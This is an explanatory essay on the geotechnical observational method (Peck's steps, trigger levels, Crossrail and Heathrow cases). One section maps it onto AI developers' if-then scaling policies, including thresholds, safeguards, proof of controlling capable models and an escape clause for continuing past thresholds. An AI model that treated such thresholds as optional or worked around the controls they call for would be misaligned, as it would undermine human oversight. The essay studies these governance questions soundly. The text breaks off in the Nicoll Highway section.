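# Staged AI deployment with triggers set in advance: lessons from the observational method in geotechnical engineering

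## The observational method and AI scaling policies: the basics

The observational method is a procedure in geotechnical engineering, the engineering of soil and rock. Engineers start building before they know exactly how the ground will behave. They decide beforehand what to measure, which readings will require action and what that action will be, and they change the design during construction if the measurements show they need to. Karl Terzaghi, the Austrian engineer who founded modern soil mechanics, described the procedure, and his American colleague Ralph Peck gave it its standard form in a 1969 lecture. Since 2023, many AI developers have published rules with a similar structure, often called scaling policies. Under these rules, if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further.

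### Why the ground is uncertain

A structural engineer can order steel of a known strength, but a geotechnical engineer has to work with the soil already under the site, most of which nobody sees before digging starts. Engineers drill boreholes, test samples and infer what the rest of the ground is like. Soil varies so much over short distances that the consultant Richard Ball calls a site investigation “only a snapshot of a data point” in *What is the observational method?*, a guide from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE).

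Terzaghi learned this in the 1920s, when he reviewed the design of a power station. Boreholes 50 feet apart and 60 feet deep had shown sand and gravel over a remarkably uniform stiff clay. On the evening after the crew finished digging, a jet of water burst through the clay floor of the pit and began piling up clean sand. Over the next few hours, more springs broke out along a winding line that passed near none of the boreholes. The water came from a narrow belt of wet sand a few feet below the floor.

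A designer facing uncertain ground conditions has two conventional options. One is to assume the worst conditions consistent with the borehole evidence, which usually means paying for steel and concrete that turn out to be unnecessary. The other is to assume roughly average conditions, based on experience of similar sites. Terzaghi called the first wasteful and the second dangerous. (ICE attributes this judgement to Peck, but Peck was quoting Terzaghi.) His alternative was to design for conditions less severe than the worst and monitor what happened, provided the engineer could change the design during or after construction.

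### From Terzaghi to Peck

The practice is older than Terzaghi's account of it. Between 1912 and 1922 the Swedish State Railways examined the slopes of their cuttings, where landslides had become alarmingly frequent. Engineers trimmed back or bypassed the obviously dangerous slopes. Many others were of doubtful stability, and strengthening them all would have cost too much, so the railway installed devices in those cuttings that automatically stopped approaching trains if the track bed began to move.

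Terzaghi first used the procedure in 1926, at the Granville Dam in Massachusetts. Soil tests suggested that the reservoir might leak badly unless the builders sealed part of its bank with a watertight blanket. He suspected from the geology that the leaky layers did not run far, and he put off the decision until the reservoir was full and he could measure the leakage. The blanket proved unnecessary. At Vermilion Dam in California, in the 1950s, he designed for the most probable pattern of seepage, and the builders stockpiled filter material below the dam before they let the water rise. Water came out of the natural slope in four places, which the builders covered with filters at moderate expense.

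In *Past and Future of Applied Soil Mechanics*, a 1962 comment on Terzaghi's work, Peck suspected that some engineers were designing for average conditions in the name of the observational procedure, without working out what they would do if the ground turned out to be bad. Most such designs hold up because very bad ground is uncommon, and the designer gets the credit for economy. Peck called this an abuse of soil mechanics. A run of good outcomes is therefore weak evidence that anyone has a plan for bad ones.

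Seven years later, Peck set out the full eight-step procedure in the Rankine Lecture, an annual British lecture on geotechnics, under the title *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). O'Brien, Liew and colleagues still recommend the steps as a checklist in *The Observational Method*, a paper for a June 2026 conference in Vienna.

An invented example shows how they work. A contractor has to dig a basement ten metres deep in clay, next to an old brick building. Before digging, the crew installs a wall to hold back the soil, and horizontal props across the hole brace the wall. Props cost money and get in the way of the digging, and it is unclear whether the job needs two levels of them or three.

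1. Explore the site well enough to know the general pattern and properties of the soil, though not every detail. The boreholes show firm clay with some soft patches.
2. Assess the most probable conditions, and also the most unfavourable ones conceivable. Most probably the soft patches are small and separate. At worst they join up behind the wall.
3. Base the design on a working hypothesis about behaviour under the most probable conditions. Here that means two levels of props.
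4. Choose what to measure, and calculate the values to expect if the hypothesis is right. The critical observation is the inward movement of the wall, and the calculation gives 20 mm by the end of the dig.
5. Calculate the same quantity for the most unfavourable conditions. The answer is 50 mm, and the building next door would suffer unacceptable cracks at 40 mm.
6. Choose in advance a response to every significant deviation that anyone can foresee. The engineers design a third level of props, keep the steel on site and fix 30 mm as the reading at which the crew starts to install it.
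7. Take the measurements and work out from them what the conditions really are.
8. Change the design to fit. If the wall reaches 30 mm the third level goes in, and otherwise the crew finishes the basement with two.

Peck regarded the sixth step as the essential one. Without it, he said, engineers give the procedure no "more than lip service". He also cautioned that how fully engineers can follow the steps depends on the nature and complexity of the work, a caveat that later users have often ignored.

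Practitioners now dispute the third step. O'Brien and colleagues find that geotechnical engineers, structural engineers, owners and contractors seldom agree on what the most probable conditions are, especially where an old building and the soil affect each other. They also cite the tunnelling engineer Alan Muir Wood, who observed in 2000 that starting from the most probable conditions usually costs more in the end than starting cautiously. They advise starting with a cautious design and relaxing it as the readings allow, a variant known as progressive modification.

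An excavation in Singapore's business district shows how a project can start with a cautious design and leave out parts of it when measurements allow. Gaba and McGowan, in *The new CIRIA C760 Observational Method implementation framework and its potential application*, describe the excavation, which went more than 40 metres deep in the Fort Canning Boulder Bed. This formation is so hard to sample that engineers feared their usual conservative figures were far too pessimistic. They prepared two designs, and the more cautious one called for up to six levels of temporary props. The contractor could leave out a level if the wall had moved less than 12 mm measured from the previous propping point and less than 50 mm in total, and the ground alongside had settled no more than predicted. In the main excavation, the contractor installed none of the six levels.

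The savings were in props because the team could still change them. A wall can't be changed once it is in the ground, so the designer has to choose its depth and strength at the outset. If the wall is too weak, extra props may or may not make up for it.

### Planned use and the way out of a crisis

Engineers also use the observational method after a job has started to go wrong, which Peck called the "best way out" use. In the industry guidance that Gaba and McGowan present, planned use is called *ab initio* (from the start) and this use *ipso tempore* (in the moment). At Newton Station in Singapore, crews installing a retaining wall struck an unforeseen buried channel full of soft marine clay. The engineers designed a raft of cement-hardened soil that successfully propped the wall from below the final floor level. They had to devise this remedy after finding the problem, and ground conditions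 allowed enough time for it.

Approval takes time as well. In Singapore, independent checkers and the building authority must approve every design change during construction before the crew can act on it. Gaba and McGowan report that the schedule often leaves too little time to approve an unplanned change, even where the wall is behaving better than expected and the change would only save money. A team that plans for a change from the start can submit both the original and the alternative design for approval before it digs. The response time, from a change in the wall's behaviour to a contingency measure being in place, includes decision and approval as well as installing the steelwork.

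### Four requirements

For O'Brien and colleagues the method is safe only where four things hold, and a shortfall in any of them rules it out:

- The engineers can obtain the critical observations reliably and soon enough.
- They can put contingency measures in place in time.
- The ground and the structures are not prone to sudden collapse, or to progressive collapse, in which one failure brings on the next.
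- Everyone involved supports the method, because a designer and a contractor who do not trust each other will be slow to share readings and slow to act on them.

To interpret instrument readings reliably, engineers need a record of the construction work. A wall movement of 5 mm on a day when the crew dug out two metres of clay means something different from the same movement on a Sunday, when no one was digging. Engineers also have to install some instruments well before construction to learn how much the readings drift with the weather and the seasons.

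The condition about sudden collapse is the hardest to check. In 1962 Peck described two grain elevators that illustrate the difficulty. They stood close together on almost the same soil, carried about the same loads and rested on vertical piles driven through soft deposits to a firm base. Elevator A began to move sideways after some 20 years, and the movement doubled about every five years. When it passed one foot, the alarmed parties added support in time. Elevator B showed no visible movement, so people thought it was more stable. Then some minor incidents slightly altered its loads, and it collapsed completely within a day or two.

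The difference lay in a few slanting timber piles under elevator B, which had been stiff enough to stop the sideways movement and were therefore carrying very high loads. When one or a few of them snapped, the soil could not adjust quickly enough to take over their load. Engineers call this kind of sudden loss of strength, with little or no measurable warning, brittle failure. More monitoring would not have helped. Peck admitted that, if consulted beforehand, he would quite possibly have advised careful measurements, with no repairs unless the movement accelerated, and that the collapse would have happened exactly as it did. In his judgement, even a rough structural analysis would have pointed to the slanting piles.

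### Green, amber and red

Where the four requirements hold, engineers commonly express their trigger levels as a traffic light, a scheme that the British engineer Alan Powderham published in the 1990s. While readings stay in the green zone, work continues as planned. In the amber zone, the team examines the instruments that show a marked change and analyses what the readings imply. At the red trigger, the team starts the contingency measure. The red limit, which the movement must not reach, is some way beyond the red trigger. In the basement example, the red trigger is 30 mm and the red limit is 40 mm.

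O'Brien and colleagues list ten factors that affect these values, most of which differ from site to site. The accuracy of the instruments largely determines where green ends, since frequent false alarms would make the team less ready to respond. The gap between red trigger and red limit depends on how quickly the movement could become critical and how long the contingency measure takes to install. On some recent jobs at confined sites, engineers have dropped amber because better instruments and data systems have made it less necessary.

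In cities, the red limit usually marks damage to a neighbouring building or tunnel, while the ground itself is still far from collapse. If a contingency measure is slightly late, the result may be cracked masonry and a compensation claim. Where the limit marks the collapse itself, the same delay could allow the ground to collapse.

### What Eurocode 7 requires

Engineers had used the method for decades before any code of practice provided for it. Eurocode 7, the European standard for geotechnical design, was the first to permit it explicitly, in 2004. Before construction starts, its clause 2.7 requires the designer to:

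- establish acceptable limits of behaviour;
- assess the range of possible behaviour, and show an acceptable probability that the real behaviour will stay within the limits;
- draw up a monitoring plan that will reveal whether it does, early enough and with readings close enough together for contingency actions to succeed;
- make sure that the instruments respond, and the team analyses the results, quickly enough for the way the situation could develop;
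- prepare a plan of contingency actions.

Once work is under way, the team must assess the results at suitable stages and carry out the planned actions if behaviour goes outside the limits. Gaba and McGowan read the wording on early monitoring as calling for a verification phase at the start of excavation, while changes are still easy. O'Brien and colleagues are less impressed by the clause because it does not mention communication between designers and builders and implies that design changes are always corrective. In their experience, most changes are improvements made possible by good readings. They rate Peck's list at least as highly as the clause.

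The second generation of the code will have fully replaced the first by 2028. In *2nd generation of Eurocode 7*, another paper from the Vienna conference, Schweckendiek and Korff explain that the 2024 text makes the observational method one of four recognised ways to show that a structure is safe, on the same level as ordinary calculation with safety factors. In exchange, it requires more preparation. The designer must work out a range of complete designs, or "design variants", that covers every foreseeable response of the ground, and must check each variant against both collapse and loss of normal use. The contingency plan must include methods for preventing immediate failure and instructions for choosing the prepared variant that fits the ground's actual behaviour. This preparation takes design time, and Schweckendiek and Korff warn that too many variants, or badly chosen ones, would use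 up the savings.

Under the new text, the designer also may not use the method at all if monitoring cannot detect a failure in its early stages. This rule would have applied to Elevator B.

### The margin rule

The code requires a response that is quick enough and leaves the designer to work out what that means. For a wall that moves at a steady rate the arithmetic is short. Call the limit L, the trigger T, the rate of movement v and the response time R. When the wall reaches the trigger it has a distance of L − T left, and at rate v it covers that distance in (L − T) / v days. The contingency measure arrives in time only if

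(L − T) / v > R.

Suppose that in the basement example it takes seven days to confirm the reading, decide what to do, and fit the third level of props. If the wall moves 1 mm a day, it takes ten days to go from 30 mm to 40 mm, so the props are in with three days to spare. At 2 mm a day it takes five days, and the building cracks two days before the props are in.

A designer can rearrange the inequality to find the highest trigger that still works, which must be below L − vR:

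| Rate of movement | Days from 30 mm to 40 mm | Trigger must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm a day | 10 | 33 mm |
| 2 mm a day | 5 | 26 mm |
| 3 mm a day | 3.3 | 19 mm |

The bottom row shows a case where the method does not work. The engineers expect 20 mm of movement even if all goes well, so a trigger at 19 mm would go off even if nothing were wrong with the wall. They could look for a quicker contingency measure. If there is none, they have to install the third level of props from the start.

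The relevant v is the rate under the most unfavourable conditions, because a wall in good ground will probably never reach the trigger. The engineers know least about this rate. The movement may also speed up. If its rate is proportional to the movement so far, as was roughly true at elevator A, the time from trigger to limit shrinks to (T / v) × ln(L / T), where v is the rate when the wall reaches the trigger. If v is 1.3 mm a day, the team has 7.7 days when the movement is steady and 6.6 when it accelerates, so a seven-day response would be in time only if the movement is steady. Infrequent readings reduce the time further, because a team that measures once a week may learn of the crossing almost a week late.

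Schweckendiek and Korff describe a more formal approach that deals with such uncertainties together. The engineer sets the threshold at the reading where the probability of failure, given that reading, equals the maximum the safety requirement allows. The simple inequality makes it easier to see the designer's trade-off among a wider margin, a slower process and a faster response.

### If-then rules for AI

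The developer of a frontier model, an AI model at or near the most capable in existence, also builds under uncertainty, because nobody can confidently predict before training what the next model will be able to do. Developers therefore run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

The proposal to tie such tests to binding consequences dates from early 2023. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, traces it to METR, the Californian non-profit where he directs policy, and to advisers including the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Such a policy was originally called a “responsible scaling policy”, and companies have since adopted other names. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that it would be unprepared to handle safely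 today. For each threshold, it lists the safeguards that a model with that ability would require.

For the biological-weapons threshold, the safeguards might be strong assurance that the model refuses such requests, and enough security to stop outsiders from stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training the refusals away. A model that could automate AI research might need security against hostile states, or proof that the developer can control it. Painter conceded in February 2025 that such proof might not yet be technically possible. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer halts further development until they are.

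In Peck's terms, the evaluation is the critical observation, the threshold is the trigger level and the safeguards are the contingency measures. The halt corresponds to stopping the dig. It reduces v to zero in the margin rule, so a slow response no longer matters, but much then depends on whether the developer would really stop. Painter describes the thresholds as red lines and mentions no separate limit beyond them. On that description, a developer that crosses a threshold unprepared has no margin and can rely only on the halt.

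Painter's case for the scheme resembles Terzaghi's case for observing the ground. People disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive, if they arrive at all. Sceptics lose little under an if-then rule, because if they are right, no test will ever reach a threshold and no costly safeguard will be required. Painter adds that such policies have led companies to hire more security and safety staff, since managers can see that this work might one day delay the next model. He offers no figures to support this impression, and his organisation devised the idea and advises companies on it.

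Painter acknowledged weak points. Most safety arguments at the time held that a model was safe because it could not yet do the dangerous thing. An evaluation supports that argument only if the testers make the tasks harder until the model fails, which establishes an upper bound on its ability. Painter thought company reports slid too easily into describing what a model could do without establishing that bound. Companies could also be slow to respond. Some had reached the frontier of research with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that installing the required security might mean stopping all other work and putting the whole team on it.

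In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the general idea under the name "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. The approach had already spread well beyond its inventors by then. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntarily agreeing to publish policies with thresholds and matching safeguards. In February 2025 Painter put the number of signatories at up to 20, some of which were still publishing their policies.

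METR's original proposal also had an escape clause, which Peck's eight steps lack. A developer could continue past its own threshold if it concluded that other developers' models already posed an intolerable risk and that pausing would make matters worse. It would have to notify the authorities, press for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was now real. Some company policies adopted similar language. In 2025, Painter's list of open questions still included what would count as pressing for intervention and how much a company would have to disclose.

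## London excavations and tunnels: uses, refusals and the 1994 Heathrow collapse

Over about the past three decades, engineers have used the observational method on several large London excavations, usually to leave out temporary props. They have rejected it where a failure could happen faster than anyone could respond. In October 1994, three tunnels collapsed at Heathrow Airport. Advocates of the tunnelling technique used there often said they were following the observational method.

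### Testing whether a prop is needed

The Limehouse Link is a road tunnel in London's Docklands. Its design called for heavy steel props at mid-height between the retaining walls, but the parties disagreed about how much load the props would carry and whether the walls needed them at all. *The Art of Achieving Agreement to use the Observational Method*, by O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, describes a trial that settled the matter. In one section, the crew installed the props with a 25 mm gap between the wall and one end of each prop. If the wall needed support, it would move inwards and close the gap. The gap did not close, so the props were unnecessary.

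This was a safe way to find out because the contingency measure was in place before the test began. The response time in the margin rule was close to zero, since nobody had to read an instrument, call a meeting or fetch steel.

Most excavations offer no such simple test, and engineers have to infer from early readings how the wall will behave later. At Tottenham Court Road, a station on the Crossrail line under central London, the design for the western ticket hall had five levels of temporary props. Chen, Nicholson and colleagues (2015) report in *Application of the Observational Method on Crossrail projects* that by the end of the third stage of digging the wall had moved at most 13 mm, against a prediction of 23 mm. The engineers then did a back-analysis, adjusting their model of the ground until it reproduced the measured movement. They ran the adjusted model through the remaining stages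 without the fifth and lowest level of props, designed contingency measures and recalculated the trigger levels. The crew left out the fifth level, which saved four weeks and £715,000.

At Canary Wharf station, engineers used similar reasoning to omit some inclined props and a bank of soil that would have supported the end walls. Chen and colleagues put the saving at about £500,000.

### Why engineers start from a cautious design

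Both Crossrail teams began with a conventional design and removed parts of it. In Peck's third step, the crew instead starts with the support that the most probable conditions require and adds more if the readings are bad. ICE knows of few recent examples of this approach, because designing walls on most probable values is not normal practice.

Tunnelling near the Mansion House, an eighteenth-century building of national importance in the City of London, shows why the parties so seldom agree on the most probable conditions. The engineers did not know how stiff the old structure was, and a large building next door affected how both would settle. O'Brien and colleagues think that even unlimited computing power would not have produced agreement. Agreement is also difficult because the same assumptions about soil stiffness may be cautious for predicting the settlement behind a wall but less cautious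 for predicting how much the wall itself will bend.

A stronger reason to start cautiously is that delays are then less dangerous. A job that starts with too little support stays safe only if someone notices the problem and acts in time. When a job starts with enough support, the team acts only to save money, so if an instrument breaks or a decision comes late, the crew installs the prop as designed and the project loses the saving.

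When using progressive modification, O'Brien and colleagues usually start close to what Eurocode 7 calls characteristic values, which are deliberately cautious estimates. They adjust this starting point according to experience with similar works and ground. If they lack that experience or are unsure how movements will develop over time, they recommend a trial on site first. Time matters particularly in clay, where water pressures adjust slowly and a wall may keep moving after digging stops.

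### Verification points at the Moorgate shaft

The Moorgate shaft, at Crossrail's Liverpool Street station, was the deepest on the line at 42 metres. A century-old Northern line tunnel ran less than five metres from its east wall, so the designers limited that wall's movement to 30 mm and allowed the other walls 45 mm. They were more concerned about movement than strength.

The job was also late because contractors had needed an extra 11 months to pull out the foundation piles of a demolished office block, and a tunnelling machine was due to pass through the shaft. *An innovative Verification Process speeds construction of Crossrail's Moorgate shaft* (Farooq, Place and colleagues, 2016) describes how the designer, Mott MacDonald, looked for ways to save time. A more realistic computer model showed that the lower of two levels of steel props was unnecessary. The team wanted evidence from the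 shaft itself to support the other savings.

It drew every remaining support into the construction plans, including four extra concrete slabs that the crew would cast across the floor of the hole as it went down. The default was to build everything. The project manager could order the crew to leave something out only after a verification point, a planned review at which the designers compared the measured movements with the model, corrected the model and predicted the rest of the dig. The schedule had three of them:

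| Depth of dig | Decision planned for the review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 19 m | Leave out two concrete strips bracing the shaft from east to west | Postponed; the team later left them out |
| 26 m | Merge two stages of construction | Merged |
| 30 m | Leave out the remaining level of steel props | Left out |

An independent checker worked in parallel with the designers and had to agree before any support was left out. The checker received both the raw and the processed readings. This addressed the problem of slow approval, because the checker already had the data at a verification point and attended the review.

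At the first review, three walls had moved less than predicted, but the east wall, beside the Underground, had moved more. The designers at first suspected the instruments, then learned that another operation had been injecting grout into the ground beside that wall during the dig. It was also unclear how well two buried cross walls were bracing the shaft. The team postponed its decision on the concrete strips.

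At the second review, the designers modelled the grouting and ran the calculation with the cross walls at full, one-tenth and zero stiffness. On site, engineers found clay trapped in the joints at the ends of the cross walls, though the joints were still transferring load. The excavation went no deeper during the two-week review.

In the pessimistic version of the model, the east wall might reach its amber trigger by the time the dig reached the bottom. Chen and colleagues report that London Underground reassessed the effect on its tunnel and accepted the forecast. It mattered that London Underground made this decision, because as the tunnel's owner it would have suffered any damage and it had no stake in the shaft's schedule. The wall never reached the original trigger levels. The process saved 14 weeks, and the tunnelling machine was not held up. The plan had allowed for leaving out the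 four extra slabs, but the crew kept them all because they worked so well.

Engineers at Nine Elms station, south of the Thames, used a simpler version with only green and red zones. They used back-analysis to judge whether later stages would reach the red trigger, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

### Where the method was unsafe

O'Brien and colleagues also list three places where engineers could not use the method safely. One was on the Limehouse Link, where the road crossed Limehouse Basin and the builders needed a temporary cofferdam, a watertight enclosure of steel sheet piles with several levels of props. Its designers had based it on most probable values. A trial with a gap at the mid-height props had supported leaving props out elsewhere on the project, but a similar trial at the cofferdam indicated that the wall might fail in bending within seven days. That was too little time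 to install a contingency measure.

At Heathrow's Terminal 5, tunnels near the planned basement were lined with unbolted precast concrete segments, held together by the pressure of the surrounding ground. Digging nearby relieves some of that pressure, and if too much is lost, the lining may collapse suddenly. The engineers would have needed to monitor the total compression around the lining ring, but they could not measure it reliably. They carried out local works to remove the danger and used the observational method for most of the basement.

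In the third case, tunnelling for the Heathrow Express moved the ground under three multi-storey car parks at the airport. Car parks 1 and 3 were undamaged. Car park 1A looked much the same and moved less, but it cracked rapidly at only 5 to 10 mm of movement, which no one had expected. Its stiff columns were cast solidly into both the first-floor slab and separate foundations, and no beams tied those foundations together, so a small sideways movement bent the columns sharply. O'Brien and colleagues call the building a far outlier, but an engineer who had set its trigger level from the other two car parks would have set it too high.

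### The Heathrow collapse

The Heathrow Express links Paddington station to the airport. Its station under the central terminals was to have three parallel tunnels, with the concourse between two platform tunnels. The builders used the New Austrian Tunnelling Method (NATM), in which a crew digs about a metre at a time and sprays concrete on the exposed ground until the lining forms a closed ring. Nobody had used the method in London clay before, except in a trial tunnel on the site.

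BAA, the airport's owner, hired Balfour Beatty to design and build the tunnels, and Balfour Beatty hired the Austrian firm Geoconsult as specialist designer. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its findings on the collapse in 2000. According to the summary in Tunnels and Tunnelling's *underground movement*, Balfour Beatty certified the quality of its own work, and BAA only audited that system.

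The fullest engineering account of the Heathrow collapse is in Muir Wood's *Tunnelling* (2000). He was not a neutral observer, because he sat on the board that supervised HSE's investigation and later appeared as HSE's expert witness. He had also long criticised splitting tunnel projects between separate firms.

Work on the concourse tunnel began in May 1994. The crews were meant to advance 4.2 metres a week but managed about 1.5. To catch up, Balfour Beatty started on the platform tunnels in September, driving both at once. HSE found that no one, including Geoconsult, objected.

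Surveyors monitored the tunnel by tracking optical targets on the inside of the lining, and they usually plotted the movements daily. At one position, cells in the concrete also measured stress. But the crews did not maintain the targets well. One 18-metre stretch had none, and broken ones elsewhere went unreplaced for some time.

The first clear warning was the settlement of Camborne House, a two-storey building above the concourse. Geoconsult had predicted 9 mm, although the trial tunnel had suggested about 25 mm. By mid-August the building had settled more than 25 mm, and the team pumped in grout to lift it. The grout pressure pushed the tunnel roof down by at least 60 mm and cracked the lining.

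Crews then dug through the metre of clay that served as a roadway and exposed the tunnel floor. They had built the floor in two halves, and at the joint one half had slid up over the other. They repaired about 20 metres of the floor. They did not examine the oldest stretch, beside the access shaft, even though targets there already showed unusual distortion and the workers who built it had still been learning the technique.

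That stretch kept distorting through September, slightly faster over time. The rate rose markedly in the last week of the month and kept rising as the platform tunnels got closer.

Muir Wood shows that interpreting this would have taken little calculation. From the stress in the lining, he estimates that a sound floor should have shortened by no more than 0.04 per cent, or about 3 mm across its 8 metres. The surveys were incomplete, but they convinced him that the floor had been defective for almost the whole period of measurement. A trigger level would also have been easy to set. For example, if the designer allows the lining to shorten by 0.1 per cent, the limit on inward movement of the wall is 4 mm for a tunnel with a radius of 4 metres.

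Geoconsult gave the other firms no such figure, so no one was obliged to act on any reading. Its one engineer on site with NATM experience was also covering the works at Terminal 4. The designers could ask for faulty work to be corrected, but the requests took days to go through, and by then the defect might be under a metre of clay. The readings led BAA to question whether the tunnel was sound, but Balfour Beatty dismissed the concern. BAA could have insisted on an investigation, but under the contract that would have been a major "compensation event", for which the contractor can claim extra time and money. In practice, the decision to stop was largely left to the contractor, which was behind schedule and inspecting its own work.

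On 18 October Geoconsult said it was worried too and asked for an investigation, which began the next day. Crews uncovered more of the floor, found the same kind of broken joint and patched it with concrete, but the patches failed. Everyone left the tunnels at about 00:45 on 21 October. The first collapse came half an hour later, and others followed over the next two days, bringing down buildings at the surface but hurting nobody.

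HSE concluded that the collapse had "all the hallmarks of an organisational accident" (quoted in New Civil Engineer's *Heathrow Express collapse*, 2012). It blamed about three months of unchecked bad workmanship, the damage from the grouting and the poor repairs that followed. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to safety offences and was fined £1.2 million. Geoconsult denied the charges but was convicted by a jury and fined £500,000.

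### Whether this was the observational method

The work at Heathrow did not meet Peck's standard for the observational method. The team took measurements, his seventh step, without having prepared a response to each foreseeable deviation, his sixth. It had no agreed trigger level, and the patching in October was improvised.

HSE's *Safety of New Austrian Tunnelling Method (NATM) Tunnels* (1996), a general review of the technique, notes that NATM's proponents often describe their monitoring as an application of the observational method. HSE objected that the method is "not a safety procedure as such" and said that contingency plans must exist before work starts. It also held that engineers should change a design during construction only to improve one that is already robust, which is a stricter position than Peck's.

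Heathrow is still best counted as a failed attempt at the observational method. If every failed project were excluded for not having used the real method, no failure could count against it. Muir Wood himself classed this type of tunnelling as based on the observational method, and in September 1994, a month before the collapse, he warned that it was especially unsuited to a project divided among separate firms. The failure lay in the trigger levels and the authority to act on them, which are the parts of the method hardest to see from outside.

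The Heathrow collapse developed gradually, unlike the brittle failure of Peck's elevator B. Muir Wood estimates that the ring had to lose about 4 per cent of its perimeter, or roughly a metre, before it gave way. The engineers had two months to act after they first saw a broken floor joint, and more than three weeks after the movement clearly sped up. Muir Wood thinks that competent attention to any one of the main faults would probably have prevented the collapse.

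Most NATM failures happen at the tunnel face, where crews are still digging and the ring is not yet closed. HSE found monitoring of little value there because the ground can fall before anyone has time to support it. It suggested thinking of the "stand-up time" of an unsupported clay face as a "fall-down" time, and advised designing the face to be stable at every stage without relying on readings.

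### The recovery

The builders filled the damaged tunnels with foamed concrete and then sank a round cofferdam, 60 metres across and 30 metres deep, around the collapsed area. NEC's *Heathrow Express Tunnels, London, UK* describes this work and puts the extra cost at £150 million, which BAA and Balfour Beatty shared. It reports that the railway was finished only six months late. NEC publishes the contract form used on the project and gives it some of the credit.

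Muir Wood, drawing on press reports, gives a broader set of costs: £170 million for the two companies and their insurers, £50 million for disruption at the airport, and £200 million for stopped work on the Jubilee line, where other crews were using the same technique. The original tender was about £60 million.

BAA decided against a legal fight with its contractor that it thought might last ten years, and the parties changed the terms instead. Mott MacDonald, which had designed the permanent works, also took over design of the sprayed-concrete tunnels. A target contract replaced the old payment terms, and the companies began working as a single team. TunnelTalk's *Heathrow rises from the mire and shines* describes the later tunnelling as faultless and raises the question of why it had not been so in the first place. The clay and the main contractor had not changed, so the new arrangements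 plausibly explain part of the improvement, along with the attention that follows a disaster.

After the Heathrow collapse, HSE asked the teams on other NATM projects not to restart work until they could show that the risks were under control. It examined more than 30 proposals and found significant deficiencies in all but the smallest and simplest, although each project had advisers of international standing.

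### Contracts and incentives

Whether engineers use the observational method often depends on the contract. Under a traditional contract, the contractor prices a fixed design. Leaving out a row of props then means extra analysis, extra instruments and an argument with the client, and the contractor may receive none of the savings. The original Limehouse Link contract prevented design changes during construction. The parties added a value-engineering clause well after work had started, and O'Brien and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone in Britain had introduced the method this way.

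Such a clause lets each party propose a change that would benefit the project. The client may refuse but must give reasons, and the contractor may then revise and resubmit the proposal. The contract sets out how the parties divide any savings, according to the risk each one takes. O'Brien and colleagues have found this to be the crucial step in getting the method adopted. They add that persuading everyone can still take many months and usually needs a determined advocate. Independent checking can also be an obstacle if the checker is slow or sends junior staff.

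ICE now recommends the latest NEC contract as well suited to the observational method because it includes a value-engineering clause. The contract descends from the form used at Heathrow, and Muir Wood regarded that earlier form as an underlying cause of the collapse. NEC recalls that his criticism set off what New Civil Engineer called "an avalanche of defense". He objected to BAA applying the form to an unfamiliar kind of tunnelling without the extra controls the work needed, but he did not think the form was unusable.

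A savings clause also creates a bias, because it pays the contractor and designer when the readings justify less support but not when they conclude that the original design was right. At Moorgate, an independent checker and the owner of the neighbouring tunnel limited the influence of that incentive on the decision. At Heathrow, there were much weaker checks on the contractor's interest in continuing work.

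### A record written by practitioners

Most of the published success stories come from people who practise the method for a living. Hock Liong Liew of Mott MacDonald, the firm that designed the Moorgate shaft, co-wrote both Crossrail papers and both 2026 papers by O'Brien and colleagues. In a newer London account, *Effective Implementation of the Observational Method for the HS2 Old Oak Common*, Angelino, Sharratt and Hardy of the consultancies WSP and Arup describe work on a station box 840 metres long. Arup and Mott MacDonald were also among the sponsors of the first conference on the method, held in London in March 2026, according to *1st Observational Method Conference*, a notice from the international society for soil mechanics (ISSMGE).

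The reports may still be accurate, since the people who ran a project know it best, and the wall movements and dates are specific enough for other engineers to challenge. But a consultancy has little reason to write up a job on which the readings justified no change, and it has good legal reasons not to publicize one that went wrong. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that flawed applications of the method have led to failures, but they don't name any. On a tunnel project in Boston, the engineers had to avoid the words "observational method" because the client knew of an earlier flawed attempt. They used the method under the name of a committee on instrumentation data.

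Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for the method. Calculating one would require counting all the projects that had used it, and nobody seems to have done so. The nearest attempt is HSE's 1996 search for NATM failures, which covers only one tunnelling technique. It documented 39 significant incidents worldwide, but the records of both incidents and completed tunnels were so incomplete that HSE declined to estimate a rate. HSE also found that failures of the lining, the type that occurred at Heathrow, tended to be poorly documented.

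At Limehouse the gap stayed open, at Tottenham Court Road the wall moved less than expected, and at Moorgate the wall's movement never reached the original triggers. These projects show that engineers can use early readings to predict later movement well enough to save time and money. But none of the accounts describes a crew that hit a red trigger and had to install a contingency measure before movement reached the limit, so they provide little evidence about how reliably crews can do this.

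## Nicoll Highway, Singapore, 2004: alarm levels relaxed before a collapse

In April 2004, a deep excavation beside the Nicoll Highway in Singapore collapsed and killed four people. Wall movement had twice passed the alarm level, one of the project's trigger levels. Each time, the engineers adjusted their model of the ground, relaxed the alarm level and carried on digging.

### A trench in soft clay

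The excavation was part of the Circle Line, a metro line that Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) was building. Crews were to dig a trench from the surface, build the tunnels in it and fill it in again. A joint venture of two contractors, Nishimatsu and Lum Chang, designed and built the temporary works that held the trench open. At a planned depth of 33 metres, the trench was the deepest excavation in marine clay in Singapore, according to the Committee of Inquiry's interim report of September 2004, *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite*. Metro builders had worked successfully in reclaimed land since the early 1980s, but Endicott (2013), in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*, notes that they had dug only about 18 to 20 metres deep.

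The site was former seabed. A few metres of dredged sand lay over some 30 metres of soft clay, which was still settling under the weight. Andrew Whittle of MIT, one of LTA's experts at the inquiry, told MIT News (2008) that the strongest clay there was weaker than the weakest clay in Boston.

Two concrete walls about 20 metres apart held back the clay. As the crew dug down, they fixed steel struts across the trench at successive levels. Each strut pressed against a waler, a horizontal steel beam that spreads the force along the wall. The contractor had also injected cement to form two slabs of hardened soil, which braced the walls below the level of digging. The crew had to break out the upper slab on the way down.

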